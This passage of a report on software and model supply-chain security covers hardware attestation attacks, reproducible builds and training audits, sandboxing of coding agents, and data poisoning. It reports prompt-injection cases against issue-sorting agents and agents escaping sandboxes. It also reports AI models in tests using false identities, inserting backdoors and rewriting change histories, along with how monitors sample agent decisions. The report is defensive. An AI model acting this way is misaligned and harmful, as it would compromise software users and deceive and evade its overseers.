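The calculations slow down little, but the encrypted transfers can take much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that encryption reduces the transfer speed from 50 to 5 gigabytes per second, and that each training step takes one second of calculation. A batch of the company's emails might be 5 MB, which would still take a thousandth of a second to transfer. But training a model too large for the GPU's memory might require moving 10 GB at every step. If the GPU waits for each transfer, a step would take 3 seconds instead of 1.2.

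GPUs that train a model together also exchange data frequently, often across machines. Each connection needs protection, so a large run may lose much more time than a small one. The email company could probably train its small model on one protected GPU with little delay.

The host can still see when data moves and how much, and the company now has to trust NVIDIA's hardware and firmware as well as the processor's. The GPU driver and the training framework run inside the protected machine, so a flaw in either could expose the emails. A malicious package inside the machine can read the emails as easily as the training script can, because encryption only keeps out the host.

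### Attacks on the memory connection

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that tap the connection between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works on DDR5 and so affects the latest confidential virtual machines from both Intel and AMD.

Battering RAM used a device that cost about $50 to build. TEE.fail's device cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), whereas earlier research had put the cost of similar equipment at around $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that TEE.fail takes about three minutes but requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. An intruder would find it difficult to get both, but a cloud provider's own staff might already have them.

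Intel and AMD's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. SC Media reports that this predictability made the attack possible. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still passed Intel's and AMD's trust checks. The attack also worked against AMD processors with a newer protection called Ciphertext Hiding.

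Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one customer's data, because the thief can sign reports for software that never ran in a protected machine, including false build records. The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without protection while the attestation still passed. NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine, so it fails when that machine's attestation fails.

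Intel and AMD published advisories but do not plan to fix the problem, because they consider physical attacks outside the technology's scope. SLSA's draft track and Kettle exclude such attacks too. The exclusion is easy to miss, because people often describe confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. Even Hugenroth and colleagues, in a report dated the same month as TEE.fail, describe memory encryption as resistant to probes between the processor and memory.

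They also argue that tampering with a build is harder than stealing data, because the attacker has to act while the build runs. That is true only as long as the attestation keys are safe, because an attacker with a stolen key can sign a false record afterwards without touching the original build.

Their public log would still help. If customers accept only logged records, an attacker has to publish the false record there too. The email company could watch the log and raise an alarm if it saw a build it had never run. If a leaked key were discovered, customers could reject everything signed with it, and the company could rebuild its products on other hardware. Neither measure would restore the secrecy of emails that an attacker had already read.

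Confidential machines have also had flaws that attackers could exploit through software alone. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat AMD's protection against tampering. In 2024 another attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. Makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and because attestation reports include the firmware version, customers can refuse machines that lack them.

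### Whom the email company trusts after attestation

With an attested build, the company no longer has to trust the cloud provider's remote administrators or its hypervisor. It still has to trust the chip makers, the people who can open the server, and whoever wrote the software that records the build. If the build platform's control plane can log in to the protected machine, the company also has to trust the platform's staff. Attestation leaves fewer parties to trust, but a flaw in one widely used processor could affect every company that relies on it.

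Hugenroth and colleagues suggest a way to depend less on any single chip maker. If a build always gives identical output, a company can run it on protected machines from several makers and compare the results. A false result would then go unnoticed only if every maker's protection had failed. This suits compiled software better than model training, which seldom gives identical output.

Another approach avoids trusting special hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) presents a way to prove mathematically that a particular compiler turned given source code into a given program. Customers can check the proof without repeating the compilation. The method has so far been shown with a small C compiler, which needs far less computation than training a model.

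For now, the email company would gain most from using a confidential machine for its training job, which handles customers' private emails. It should choose a cloud provider that strictly controls who can enter its data centres, because the processor's encryption can't be relied on to stop someone who can open the server. It should also use as few training packages as possible, since attestation would record a malicious package but not stop it from running.

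## Checking a build by repeating it elsewhere

Trusting an attested build still requires trusting the hardware that signs the attestation. The email company can rely less on any one machine or platform if other people repeat its build and compare the results.

### Comparing independent builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, names Debian, Tails and NixOS, all Linux-based operating systems, among the projects that have put substantial work into reproducible builds. These projects were concerned that published source code does not protect users from a compromised build server unless someone can check that the released program came from that source.

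If the company publishes its packaging script, with every input fixed by hash, outside organisations known as rebuilders can run it on their own machines and publish the hash of the image they get. If two rebuilders' hashes match the company's, an attacker on the build machines would have had to make the same change in all three places. SLSA points out that TanStack's poisoned cache would not have reached a rebuilder, because rebuilders don't share the original build environment. Customers who install a rebuilder's copy avoid that kind of attack even if nobody compares the hashes.

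The comparison is only useful if the builders don't share a compromised tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three builders has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance of all three being compromised is one in a million. If all three use the same compiler and that is what the attacker corrupted, the chance is 1 per cent again, and the matching hashes give false reassurance. Shared inputs create the same problem, as everyone rebuilding xz from the same release archive would have compiled the same backdoor.

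Most mismatches are harmless. A tool may write the current date into a file, list files in a different order or record the name of the folder it ran in. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch is useful evidence of a problem. The practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues recorded said that few teams can use reproducible builds consistently. They also suggested running the same build on two systems at once and treating any difference as a possible sign of misconfiguration or compromise. For the email company, this would require one extra packaging job per release.

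### Thompson's compiler attack

The classic example of a shared compromised tool comes from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, and most compilers are themselves compiled by an earlier version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a backdoor when compiling it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
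2. The attacker adds a second trick, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both tricks when compiling it.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both tricks from the source.

The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets another infected compiler. Reviewing the source doesn't reveal the infection, and neither does comparing rebuilds if all the rebuilders start from the infected compiler, because their results match.

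Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). An attacker could just as well alter another program that handles programs, or even the low-level code inside a processor, where the change would be harder to find.

Attackers have since used simpler versions. wiert.me's *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions cases involving Delphi in 2009 and Xcode in 2015. In the Delphi case, a virus altered copies of the programming tool so that the programs they compiled carried the virus. In the Xcode case, app developers downloaded a doctored copy of Apple's programming tool, which added malicious code to their apps.

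### Wheeler's second compiler

David Wheeler answered Thompson in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs a second compiler of different origin. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source and T the second compiler, and let T(s) mean the program that T produces from s. The tester compiles s twice:

B = T(s)

C = B(s)

The tester then compares C with A, bit for bit.

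Compiling s with T produces B, which will not match A because T translates source code in its own way. But if nobody has tampered with either, A and B behave identically, since both came from s, so they must produce the same file when they compile the same source. Compiling s with A reproduces A, so compiling s with B should produce a file, C, that equals A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, C is clean and differs from A.

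The test works under certain conditions:

- T and the machines used for the test must not contain an attack that affects this compilation. T may be slow or have unrelated flaws.
- T must correctly handle every feature of the programming language that s uses.
- The compiler built from s must always give the same output for the same input.
- The tester must know exactly which source and settings produced A.

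A match shows that A corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly in s would pass. Even so, Wheeler's test makes Thompson's conclusion less bleak. Users don't have to write all their own software, as long as they can find one suitable compiler that the attacker didn't reach. They can also repeat the test with several compilers, so the attacker would have to corrupt every one.

### Why two training runs give different weights

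Rebuilding works well for packages and containers because compiling and copying files are mostly exact operations. Once the developers fix the inputs and remove dates and similar details, every rebuild should produce the same output. Training is different because it consists of arithmetic on rounded numbers.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of binary digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In standard double precision:

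(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and the small excess carries into the total. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5.

The discrepancy can be much larger when big numbers cancel. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) had two NVIDIA GPUs add 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 as part of a matrix multiplication. The correct sum is 0.002, but while an A100 returned 0.0020, an L40S returned 0.

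Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. To calculate each weight's adjustment, a GPU divides the additions among thousands of parallel threads. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs on the same card. *FoldAttention* (2026) tested attention, a central calculation in language models, and found that the ordinary GPU programs repeated their results exactly for at most 8 per cent of the input shapes. Developers can choose programs that fix the order, but results may still differ between GPU models because they divide the work differently.

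Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. Developers usually fix a seed, the starting value for the random-number generator. But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that each type of chip has its own generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and an ordinary processor. The order of the training examples can also depend on how many GPUs share the work.

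These differences start small but can grow because each training step builds on the last. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The weights drifted further apart as training went on. Models trained this way can have similar overall accuracy but disagree on many individual cases.

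Accepting weights that are close enough allows for rounding errors, but it also lets a dishonest trainer make changes of the same size, which can add up over many steps. Requiring an exact match prevents this. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 method, replayed parts of a run and allowed for small numerical differences, and other researchers later found ways to fool it.

### Making training repeat exactly

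Making a training run exactly repeatable on identical hardware now adds fairly little time. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it with minimal slowdown, mainly to make faults easier to trace. The deterministic modes of two widely used attention programs take 19 and 24 per cent longer than their normal modes. With *FoldAttention*'s replacement, a full training step for a billion-parameter model took within 0.5 per cent of the normal time, and three 2,000-step runs gave identical weights.

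Matching results across different hardware is harder. Srivastava and colleagues calculate each layer in double precision and then round to single precision, which has fewer digits. Differences between GPUs begin in the last digits, so rounding normally removes them. This fails when a value lies almost halfway between two single-precision numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer keeps a log of rounding directions, and the auditor, who repeats the training, copies the trainer's choice in these cases.

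The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones, so the trainer has to log far more. The log for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, took 18 to 20 MB per step. For ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million, it took 91 to 96 MB. Training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its 50,000 images takes about 78,000 steps, so the full log would exceed 7 TB.

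A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU could also choose the rounding directions to suit itself. Srivastava and colleagues think this poses little risk. Their better argument is that differences between GPUs changed the model much less than shuffling the training data did, and customers already accept any shuffle. They also argue that few choices are available, but that isn't very reassuring, because even 25 choices allow about 33 million combinations in a single step.

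*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Its library, RepOps, gives up some parallel work to do this and was originally limited to one GPU at a time.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to a cluster and used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. They also fixed the order of the data and the order in which machines combine their results. Anyone can replay a step of the original run on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple GPU or ordinary processor and check the outcome against a published hash.

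Training took 29.5 days on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The reproducible software was about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, or nearly seven times slower including the time spent hashing the model at every step. To limit the slowdown, the team trained with 8-bit numbers in most of the model, which made its predictions somewhat worse than those of an ordinary version trained on the same data.

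In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) require the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. They tested this on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which is what the email company does. All 2,100 steps they replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters matched exactly.

| Method | Models | Training time compared with normal | Stored for checking | Hardware that can repeat it |
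|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 23 million and 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times (auditor: 1.3 to 1.7) | 18 to 96 MB per step | Three types of NVIDIA GPU |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion; fine-tuning of 8 billion | 1.7 to 4.7 times; 2.3 times | Saved checkpoints | Different NVIDIA GPUs, one at a time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | About 5 times, or 6.7 with hashing | A checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors |
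| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning of 1.5 billion and 7 billion | 1.1 to 1.8 times | A checkpoint every 5 steps in the main tests | Matching GPU and software |

Badash and colleagues take a different approach that wouldn't slow the trainer down. They worked out exactly how several NVIDIA GPUs round and add during matrix multiplication, then wrote software that imitates this on an ordinary processor. The software matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random tests on small matrices. So far it covers only matrix multiplication, and the researchers have not used it to repeat a whole training run.

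Such imitations could also address Thompson's problem. Everyone who audits Open-1B relies on RepOps, so a backdoor in that library could corrupt the original run and every replay in the same way. A second program, written by someone else to follow the same arithmetic rules, would serve the same purpose as Wheeler's second compiler.

### Finding out which run was wrong

If two companies train the same model and get different weights, the customer has to find out which one made a mistake or cheated. Repeating the entire run would show which, but a customer who could afford that might not have hired a company to do the training.

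Arun and colleagues describe a procedure that takes less computation. Each trainer submits hashes of its checkpoints, and a referee looks for the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. The trainers repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, hashing more often, until they find the first step on which they disagree. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step. The referee recalculates at most one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, to see who was right.

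For an 8-billion-parameter model, saving 20 checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes, and the trainers must repeat less than 6 per cent of the run during a dispute. Saving 100 takes a few terabytes but cuts the repetition to about 1 per cent. The customer gets the right weights if at least one trainer is honest, but if all of them cheat in the same way, their results match and no dispute starts.

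Mathematical proofs of correct training would not require an honest second trainer, but they are still far too slow for most models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters.

### Is the official advice realistic for models?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre includes reproducible builds among its recommended protections for models. Under this recommendation, developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can create the model themselves and verify it with a checksum, a kind of hash. The advice doesn't mention the cost of training or why someone who follows the instructions correctly may still get a different checksum.

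The advice is practical for small models. If the email company's fine-tuning takes an hour on one GPU, it can run the job again on the same type of GPU at another provider and compare hashes. It should also repeat the conversion and packaging jobs, which cost even less. The main drawback is that a second provider would have access to the customers' emails.

Few users could check a larger model this way. Open-1B is small by current standards, yet its training used about 34,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost around 100,000 dollars. A plausible hypothetical run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would use 21.6 million GPU-hours and cost about 65 million dollars at the same price, even if making it repeatable added no cost. A large developer might repeat part of such a run internally, but its customers could not be expected to.

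Many developers also can't release all the components, because their data may contain personal information or works they have no right to redistribute. Hatta adds that even publishing every component doesn't ensure that a rebuild will give identical weights. The advice is more useful as a call for openness, since users can inspect the data and code for problems without retraining anything.

### Replaying part of a run

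An auditor can use less compute by repeating only some of the training. Checkpoints divide a run into segments. The auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the steps with the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Each checkpoint must include the weights and everything else that affects the next step, such as the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset.

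The trainer has to commit to the records by handing over their hashes before the auditor randomly chooses which segments to replay. Otherwise, the trainer could limit its cheating to segments the auditor won't check.

If a run has M segments and the auditor replays r of them, the chance of missing a single altered segment is

1 − r/M

If the trainer altered one of a run's 40 segments, an auditor who replays 10 at random will miss the change 75 per cent of the time. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the auditor has to replay 36 segments. Spot checks work much better against repeated cheating. If the trainer altered five segments, replaying 10 would miss all five only 22 per cent of the time.

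Xia and colleagues give the equivalent figures for individual steps. Checking 10 steps out of 200 has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad step, a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one of five and a 41 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. Even a 5 per cent chance may deter a company whose business is training models, because if it altered one step in each of 20 jobs, it would have a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

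Repeating only a sample of training segments offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Such an attacker could replace the weights with a backdoored set in one segment and train honestly from then on. Every later segment would pass, because each correctly continues from the one before.

A sudden replacement may leave a visible jump between checkpoints, so auditors can look at suspicious segments first. Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by how unusual the changes in the model's error and weights were. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the top 15 per cent of steps included 9 of the 15 where they had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment), but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an adjustment.

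The researchers calculated how many checks each method would need for a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step, then timed audits of that size on a smaller model. Focusing on suspicious steps cut the time by 49 and 67 per cent for changes to the learning rate, but increased it by 38 per cent for skipped adjustments. Some checks should always be random, because an auditor doesn't know which kind of cheating to expect and the trainer supplies the figures used to rank the steps.

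Donaghy and colleagues propose that volunteers share the work of checking Open-1B, a public model whose training run has about 810 segments of 100 steps each. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, so one H100 would need roughly 22 minutes per step and 37 hours per segment. The entire run would take it about three and a half years, but 810 volunteers with one H100 each could finish in a few days. The result would cover the whole run only if they replayed every segment and reported honestly, so it would be sensible to give each segment to at least two people who don't know each other.

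## AI agents working inside the build

A build can be repeated elsewhere only if someone has fixed its steps in advance. A coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, chooses its next step based on what it has just read. Software teams now use agents to write code, install packages, sort bug reports and run release jobs. Anything an agent reads during this work becomes another input to the build.

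### How a stranger's text can steer a job

An attacker normally has to get code into a build to do harm there, but if an AI agent is working in the build, ordinary prose may be enough. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Planting instructions in that material is called prompt injection.

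Suppose the email company uses an agent to label the bug reports that customers post in its public repository, and one report includes a request to run a command. If the agent can only return a label, the worst outcome is a wrong label, but if it can run commands on a machine that holds a token, the report's author gains some of a developer's powers.

This happened to Cline, a coding tool with thousands of users, in February 2026. Vaughan (2026) describes how attackers put instructions in the title of an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. After the project's issue-sorting agent processed the title, the attackers stole a publishing token and released an unauthorised version of Cline. The weakness isn't limited to Cline. According to Vaughan's *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026), Anthropic's own example workflow allowed any GitHub user to start the agent.

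Agents can also have older kinds of security flaw. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would run commands hidden in the name of a code branch while preparing its container. The mistake was similar to the one at Ultralytics, and training the model to resist manipulation would not have prevented it. The GitHub tokens at risk were short-lived but had broad permissions by default.

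An agent can do damage without an attacker's prompting, for example by installing a package under a name it made up and somebody has since registered. A lock file with hashes blocks that package only if the agent can't edit the lock file. Teams like to have agents update dependencies, so a person or a separate check should look at every package the agent adds.

### How much of the work agents do at AI laboratories

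Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways to track how much of AI research and development is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

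Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how far AI had taken over each type. Claude was therefore assessing its own share of the work, and the tasks extend well beyond builds. The figures for code are more relevant. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), on the company's October stock market filing, put the share at 90 per cent.

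OpenAI (2026) described its rules for using Codex internally but gave no comparable percentages. Outside the laboratories, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

The September figures also show how little of this activity people can check. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. The low blocking rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things. Since nobody can approve a billion decisions by hand, it makes more sense to limit what a bad decision can do and reserve human review for a few important steps, such as a release.

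### Dividing an agent's workspace

An agent that runs directly on a developer's laptop can usually reach saved passwords, other projects and the company's network. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in its own microVM and separates its files, network, credentials and containers from the host's. The agent's work can also be separated from its release, which the last row of the table covers.

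| Division | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM | The host's processes and unshared files | Whatever the user shares with the agent |
| Credential proxy | The keys themselves | Use of those keys through the proxy |
| Private copy of the repository | The developer's files against changes | Reading everything in the folder |
| Filtered network | Data and outside systems | Misuse of permitted destinations |
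| Separate container engine | The host's containers and images | Helper tools that run on the host |
| Person or independent job before release | Customers | Harmful changes that the check misses |

The credential proxy is a program on the host that adds the key to each request after the request has left the microVM. Malware in the workspace therefore can't copy the key, though it may still run up a bill while the workspace exists. Docker's default settings leave a gap by letting the workspace use the developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers and sign code. The private keys stay on the host, but any process in the microVM can request a signature. The email company should turn this off unless the task needs it.

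Access that outlasts a task is especially dangerous. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious HEIF Upload Reached OpenAI’s Internal GitHub, Researchers Reveal* (2026) describes an attack that began with an image uploaded to a forum, crossed OpenAI's login system and reached an internal repository through a connected Codex account. Similarly, the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October found the owner's GitHub token in a service for AI agents. An agent's token should work only for one repository and one task, because that is all the access the agent needs.

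File sharing deserves as much thought as the choice of virtual machine. If the agent works directly in the developer's folder, its changes appear on the host at once, and some of those files run later. Git hooks, for example, are scripts that Git runs when a developer commits or pushes changes, and they don't show up in the usual list of edits. A misdirected agent could put code in a hook that later runs outside the microVM, without breaking through its boundary.

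Docker's clone mode avoids this by giving the agent a private copy. The developer reviews the agent's changes before fetching them from that copy. The agent can still read the original folder, including password files that the developer has told Git to ignore, so the developer has to store those files elsewhere.

Agents that build images need a container engine, but an agent with access to the host's engine could in effect control the host. Docker therefore runs a separate engine for them inside the microVM. This isolation does not cover local MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools) when they run on the host.

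Docker's network filter sends outgoing connections through a proxy on the host and restricts DNS lookups. Codex starts with stricter network limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that network access is off by default and that, on a user's own machine, the agent can normally touch only the current workspace. OpenAI says the same limits apply to programs the agent starts, which matters because most of the untrusted code in a build runs in those programs.

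Inside OpenAI, Codex has to ask permission to go beyond its sandbox. A second agent approves low-risk requests automatically, and higher-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authority. This reduces interruptions, but the second agent sees recent context from the first, so it may be misled by the same text. Some everyday commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, including one that displays proposed code changes. That command can't alter anything, but it may expose the agent to text written by an outsider.

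OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises running Codex as the last step of an automated job, so that no other step inherits its changes. In its example, the agent writes a review and a separate job posts it. The email company can divide its releases the same way, running the agent in a job that has no publishing rights.

### SideKernel and developers who use no sandbox

Many developers don't even use the first of these divisions. Prasakis built SideKernel, described in October 2026, to make the divisions less of a nuisance on Apple computers. A user types one command in a project folder and gets a fresh microVM with that folder inside and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already installed. A proxy on the host holds the agent's login details. Other files enter the microVM only with the user's approval, but any network port the agent opens is automatically available on the host.

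Some of this convenience weakens protection. The agent can alter or delete anything in the shared folder. The network is open until the user turns on a block, which stops all traffic except to Claude's own service. Users can also save installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, so anything harmful among them would carry over into a new microVM, much as it would from a poisoned cache.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other products in 23 tests of file sharing, networking and set-up. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12 each. Docker Sandboxes passed all five networking tests and SideKernel passed three, a difference that matters for security. SideKernel could not limit its agent to chosen destinations or list the addresses the agent had looked up.

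None of the tests tried to break out of a sandbox. Prasakis was both developer and tester, though fixed pass criteria reduced the room for favouritism. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, so the case for its safety depends on the general strength of microVMs.

The design grew out of an informal online survey. Prasakis recruited 80 people through professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community, and forums and chat channels at Georgia Tech. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38 per cent) were running them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. Among those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

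Prasakis expects the true share to be lower than 38 per cent, because a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. However, the wording may have lowered the figure. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was sufficient, and counting them would raise the share to nearly half. The sample is too small and too unrepresentative to support an estimate for developers in general. The most useful result is that most of those who had never used a sandbox had not thought of it, which suggests that safer default settings would help more than extra features.

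### The issue-sorting agent in the Codex repository

In November 2026, two researchers at Depi, a company that sells supply chain security tools, described an attack on a workflow like Cline's. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) write that they could control what OpenAI published as its official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. OpenAI used Codex to label new issues in the project's public repository. Anyone could post an issue, and its text went directly to Codex.

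Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that Depi's researchers, working in their own test environment, got the agent to run commands, escaped its sandbox and obtained tokens that the runner held but had not given to the agent. They inferred that a malicious version of Codex could be released this way, but did not demonstrate it.

Two further facts cast doubt on whether the whole route would have worked. OpenAI's public configuration set the sandbox to read-only, but the researchers tested their escape with a setting that allowed the agent to write files. The route to the release pipeline also went through the build cache, where GitHub had restricted writes by jobs that outsiders can start. Depi's evidence therefore does not fully support its claim of control over the package, although it would be serious by itself if an outsider could use a bug report to obtain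 a runner's tokens.

OpenAI corrected the configuration and replaced the agent in that workflow with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It allowed the researchers to publish and paid an initial reward of $1,000. The final assessment was still open in mid-November. Nobody has found signs of tampering in the official package.

OpenAI's guidance already warned about both weak points. By default, only people with write access to a repository can start the Codex action, but this workflow let anyone start it. The guidance also warns against relying on read-only mode alone to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges in that mode. Removing the tools was a better fix than strengthening the sandbox, because Codex never needed the tools to choose a label.

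### When the agent looks for a way out

A malicious package runs code that its author wrote beforehand, perhaps without knowing the build environment, whereas an agent can read an error message and try something else. A boundary that stops most malicious packages may therefore have to withstand hundreds of attempts by an agent, each informed by the last, even if no attacker is involved.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox during a security evaluation, and broke into Hugging Face. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after reporting in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

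In tests, AI agents have also tried to corrupt software itself. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026) describes a security exercise in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set up false accounts and submitted misleading proposals to get harmful code into mock open-source projects. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to insert a backdoor in another test. When challenged, the model used a second, false identity to vouch for its work and rewrote the project's change history.

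These tests don't show how often an agent would do such things during ordinary work, but they do show that a second account's approval is weak evidence of review if the agent could have created or controlled that account. The same goes for tests the agent can edit and logs it can rewrite.

At the email company, the agent should propose changes under its own account, which can't approve them. A separate job should then build the approved version, using tests and workflow files that the agent can't alter. Whoever approves the release should look first at new packages, install scripts and changes to the release instructions, because these can do the most damage yet take up few lines in a typical proposal.

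## What isolation cannot detect: poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious insiders

A platform has to release a build's artifact, however well it confines the build. When the email company's training job ends, the platform copies out the weights. If a poisoned email or a hostile package has shaped those weights, the damage reaches customers through the signed release.

### Lampson's confinement problem

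*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this limit, in which a customer runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can reach nothing else, it can leak the data to the program's owner, or it may "not perform as advertised". Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

A program can leak data through storage, for example by writing a file that its owner later reads. It can also use what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the load it puts on a shared machine. Legitimate channels carry information to the owner by design. Lampson's example is the bill, where a program could encode private data in the amount it charges.

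A build's artifact is also a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more data than a bill. Suppose the email company's model has 100 million weights and a malicious package hides one bit in the last digit of each. The model then carries 12.5 MB of hidden data, enough for several thousand short emails. The attacker can collect them by buying the product, even if the build had no network connection. Shrinking the model afterwards would probably destroy the hidden bits, unless the malicious package also runs in the job that shrinks it.

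Lampson's remedy, masking, lets the customer determine what goes into such a channel. If the customer can calculate the bill from a published price list, the program cannot hide anything in it. To mask an artifact, the company would have to know in advance what the file should contain. Exact rebuilding makes that possible for a container image, but seldom for trained weights.

Lampson saw no general technical solution to programs that do the wrong thing, except certifying the program itself. Incorrect results would at least give the customer evidence for a claim, but a backdoored model produces no such evidence until the trigger appears.

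### How few poisoned documents are enough

Poisoning the data is often the easiest attack because it requires no access to the build. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), even 0.1 per cent would be 260 million tokens.

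In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents in the training data mattered far more than the percentage. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

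Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size, but 100 were not enough. In the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The email company therefore can't rely on honest emails to dilute the bad ones.

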